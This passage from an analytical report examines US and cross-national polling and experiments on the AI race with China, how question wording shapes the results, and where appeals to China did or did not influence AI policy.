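- Common humanity: the same warning about accidents, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation or could do good if people managed it well.

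People then said how much they agreed with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | People | Invest more: agree / disagree | Cooperate: agree / disagree |
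|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49% / 14% | 49% / 16% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48% / 17% | 46% / 19% |
| War risk | 493 | 46% / 20% | 50% / 16% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50% / 13% | 51% / 15% |

The nationalist message, the usual form of the race argument, had no clear effect on either answer. Only the war-risk message did, and it reduced support for military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a 27% fall in the average score, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six.

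Even that effect may be due to chance. Three messages and two questions make six comparisons, and if no message worked, at least one comparison would appear significant about a quarter of the time. The common-humanity message contained the same warning about accidents and changed nothing, so any real effect probably came from Musk's remark about a world war.

The experiment also could not isolate the effect of mentioning China, because the comparison group had read about the arms race too. It tested the effect of one short text, whereas voters hear the race argument for years. It also took place before chatbots made AI familiar to most people.

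Its most useful finding is that most Americans in the study did not see beating China and cooperating with it as alternatives. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.05 between support for the two policies, where 0 means no relation and −1 means perfect opposition. Among people who had read the war-risk message, the correlation was −0.12, which is still weak.

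### A public that wants a lead and rules

Later surveys found the same pattern with regulation. In March and April 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, RAND surveyed a nationally representative panel of 2,000 American adults about leadership in AI. It paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. The same share chose 6 or more when asked how concerned they would be if China led.

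People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concluded that this worry comes from people's general view of China and not from fears about AI. If so, better information about Chinese AI would do little to reduce it. The worry also seems to have had little effect on which apps people use. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores in early 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok.

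RAND described its findings as strong public support for the White House's goal of dominating AI. But *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that the same panel also rated oversight as important. When asked how important it was that a "responsible entity" monitor and oversee the most capable AI, 78% answered 6 or more out of 10, compared with 72% for American leadership. Oversight received the top score of 10 from 48% of people, and American leadership from 37%. At least half the panel must have rated both at 6 or higher.

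The question about oversight was easy to agree with, because few people object to making some entity responsible. The panel was less sure who that should be. Asked whom they would trust to manage advanced AI, people most often chose "none of the above", ahead of partnerships between governments or between government and business. People more worried about China leaned towards American bodies, and each extra point of worry went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". But they were not more likely to say that no oversight was necessary, although the race argument against regulation depends on such a link. This estimate is rough because few people gave that answer.

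Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from its own panel on 22–28 June 2026. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, far below RAND's 72%. Another 34% called it somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%. The two surveys probably found much the same opinion but grouped the answers differently.

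Pew also found that 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. David Sacks, who often warns about losing to China, had said that month that America was six to nine months ahead. Few Americans therefore accept the premise of Trump's argument that the United States is leading and must not put its lead at risk.

Believing that China is ahead does not seem to make people want to race. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%), but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34% to 54%). The age gap was wider, with 56% of people over 64 giving leadership that much importance, compared with 26% of those under 30.

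People want both a lead in AI and strict rules for several ordinary reasons. When they rate the two goals separately, they can give both a 10 without choosing between them. They may also associate leadership with weapons and factories, and rules with chatbots that talk to children. And many may doubt that safety rules would slow American companies by much.

### How the wording makes the headline

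Pollsters can make people choose between the two goals, but the result depends on what each option includes. The clearest example is a question about banning local data centres, which was unrelated to China. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path for AI, put it to 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 57% chose a ban when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with safety rules and job protections.

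An opponent of data centres could truthfully announce that most voters want to ban them, and a developer could truthfully announce that more voters would accept them than ban them. Questions about China work in the same way. Five polls offered some version of a choice between caution and speed, or between cooperating and acting alone:

- In June 2024 AIPI commissioned a poll of 1,040 Americans, which it shared with TIME.
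- In 2025 Gallup asked about AI rules in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt set up to strengthen America against rivals such as China. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported the result.
- On 3–7 April 2026 Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, published the result for the company and names no outside sponsor.
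- On 15–18 May 2026 a Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly interviewed 1,002 registered voters for Fox News (2026).
- AIPI's poll of June 2026 put several kinds of oversight against lighter alternatives.

| Poll | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, 2024 | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be first | Careful approach: 75% in each party |
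| TIME, 2024 | Using the American lead to enforce safety limits on every country, or building as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Swartz, 2026 | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or the reverse | A majority for stricter rules |
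| Fox News, 2026 | Coordinating with other countries, or acting independently | 51% to 49% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |

The careful option in AIPI's 2024 question included protecting America from foreign adversaries, so people who chose it may have been motivated by opposition to China as much as by caution. The "no regulation" option in its 2026 poll made users solely responsible for illegal activity, a more extreme position than most politicians defend. AIPI found solid support for oversight, but the level ranged from 59% to 78%, depending partly on how the question was worded.

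Gallup's finding that 80% of respondents would accept slower AI development is more persuasive because its polling partner wants America to win the technology race and had no obvious interest in that result. But the question did not mention China, so the result shows only that people would accept delay in general.

When Change Research mentioned China in its question, more Republicans still favoured regulation than opposed it. In the company's survey of 2,299 registered voters a year earlier, a majority wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. A majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI.

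All these questions describe the risk of falling behind in mild terms. "Falling behind" could mean that Chinese chatbots become slightly better, or that China's army gains a decisive advantage. People might answer differently if a pollster spelled out the military risk, just as they might be more likely to support rules if a pollster described a disaster caused by unregulated AI. The fairest test would randomly split one sample and ask both halves the same question, mentioning China to only one half. The difference between their answers would be the effect of mentioning China.

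Headlines seldom include these details. RAND reported that most Americans see leadership in AI as "crucial". A March article on the news site Semafor, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), reported a poll in which guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than leading China in technology. The same people could hold both views. The poll's sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, is a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens, so it had a clear interest in the copyright answer.

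Voters divide more evenly on cooperation with other countries, which a slowdown would eventually need. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, while six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. AIPI found a wider margin, 55% to 26%, when it asked about coordinating with allies on standards. "Allies" sounds safer than "other countries", and AIPI also let people say they were unsure.

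### The same question in seven countries

If fear of China drove opinion, people in countries that are not racing with China should care more about safety than Americans do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) provides a rough check. It reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, relied on either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one added to a proposal's chances of being chosen.

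Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. Britons, Germans and Americans preferred safety most strongly, so living in the country that leads the AI race did not make Americans noticeably more eager for speed. Unlike people in the other democracies, Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

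The researchers asked about policing separately, after describing both its benefits, such as better crime detection, and its dangers, such as surveillance and bias. People favored safety here too, and wanted governments rather than technology companies to set the rules. This is the closest the experiment comes to the disputes over face recognition, but people chose among rules for police AI in general. The researchers did not ask whether people would accept face-matching cameras in their own street, or tell half of them about Xinjiang to see whether their answers changed. The warning argument, "Do not become China", has therefore not yet been tested the way Zhang and Dafoe tested the race argument.

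Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the preference was not statistically significant. Their support for regulating AI was still among the highest of the seven countries. Some may have been wary of criticising their government's priorities in a survey. If the answers are sincere, they suggest that ordinary people in China and in democracies want fairly similar things from AI rules, and that the bigger difference is how far they can insist on them.

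### What catches officials' attention

In AIPI's 2026 poll, only 16% of voters and 20% of Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Trump had ordered a campaign against state AI laws six months earlier. If the race argument influences policy, it probably does so more through officials than through voters.

The best experiment on officials took place in late 2021. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators' offices about AI policy. They randomly assigned emails that told a story, gave expert information, or only described the think tank. Each email also took up either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) explains that one story was about growing competition between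 the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error.

The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on links and sign-ups for an online seminar. Stories raised engagement by 34% over the plain description, and expert information raised it by 28%. In both parties, emails about competition with China did no better than emails about ethics, such as the story of an innocent man's arrest. This is some evidence, at least for state legislators in 2021, against the view in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it passed. But the experiment measured interest rather than votes, and a legislator may open a link about China in order to argue against it.

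Daniel Schiff, who ran the email experiment with Kaylyn Schiff, has also studied what officials say. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, sorted statements about AI by whether they dealt with its economic, geopolitical or ethical side, and tested whether the public's messages came before similar ones from federal policymakers. The method compares two records over time, roughly as follows:

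*officials' attention now = a × officials' earlier attention + b × the public's earlier attention + error*

Schiff tested whether the public's past attention to AI helps predict what officials say next, after accounting for what officials were already saying. He found that officials' attention to AI in general followed the public's, but that on particular themes the public influenced officials only when it discussed the economic side.

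The same method could test the race argument. A researcher could count references to China in company filings and advertisements and check whether officials' references rose afterwards. A rise would not by itself show that companies influenced officials, because both might be reacting to the same event, such as the release of a strong Chinese model.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. It lists the witnesses and groups their statements by common theme. This can show which stories recur and who gets to tell them, but a senator who repeats a story may have believed it before the hearing. Debates over particular bills are closer to the decisions legislators make. *How new issues become polarized* combines case studies of such debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois with a survey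 of 129 state legislators. The survey reached fewer than 2% of all state legislators, so the debates may be better evidence.

### Where the appeal worked and where it failed

The chip controls are the one clear case in which concern about China produced a policy. Nobody would have written rules against selling advanced chips to China without that concern, although the official reasons later changed. Officials also talked about China in private, where they had less reason to perform. According to Transformer, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China". This shows that the officials were worried about China, but not that technology companies caused the worry.

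Other cases are less certain, and in two of them the appeal plainly failed.

| Decision | Evidence that China mattered | What else could explain it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of the EU ban on social scoring | Its wording matched the popular image of China's system | European worries about discrimination | Plausible, especially for the wording |
| Pentagon's AI budget request, which rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 | Companies and a national commission had cited China to ask for more | AI became much more useful in those years | Plausible |
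| Trump's cancelled AI order, May 2026 | He gave the lead over China as his reason that day | Pressure from industry, or his dislike of regulation | Plausible, but he signed a version with a shorter testing period within two weeks |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, 2024 | Opponents had warned that the bill would help China | The governor's stated reasons, and the industry's importance to California | Not shown |
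| San Francisco's face recognition ban, 2019 | An opponent argued that the city was nothing like China | Supervisors had local reasons for the ban | Appeal failed, 8 to 1 |
| Ten-year halt to state AI laws, 2025 | Supporters said China would win without it | Senators saw no federal rules to replace the state ones | Appeal failed, 99 to 1 |

The Pentagon's suppliers had the most to gain from the race argument. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His testimony cannot explain Scale's $249 million defence contract, which dates from 2022, before he testified. Even a contract that followed such a warning would be weak evidence that the warning worked, because the Pentagon also needed Scale's services. An internal budget paper that gave the comparison as a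 reason for increasing spending would be stronger evidence.

The failed attempt to halt state AI laws is more informative, because senators of both parties wanted to beat China and still voted against the halt. Voters seem to share their practical objection. In AIPI's poll a year later, half of likely voters said states should be free to regulate AI until Congress passes its own law.
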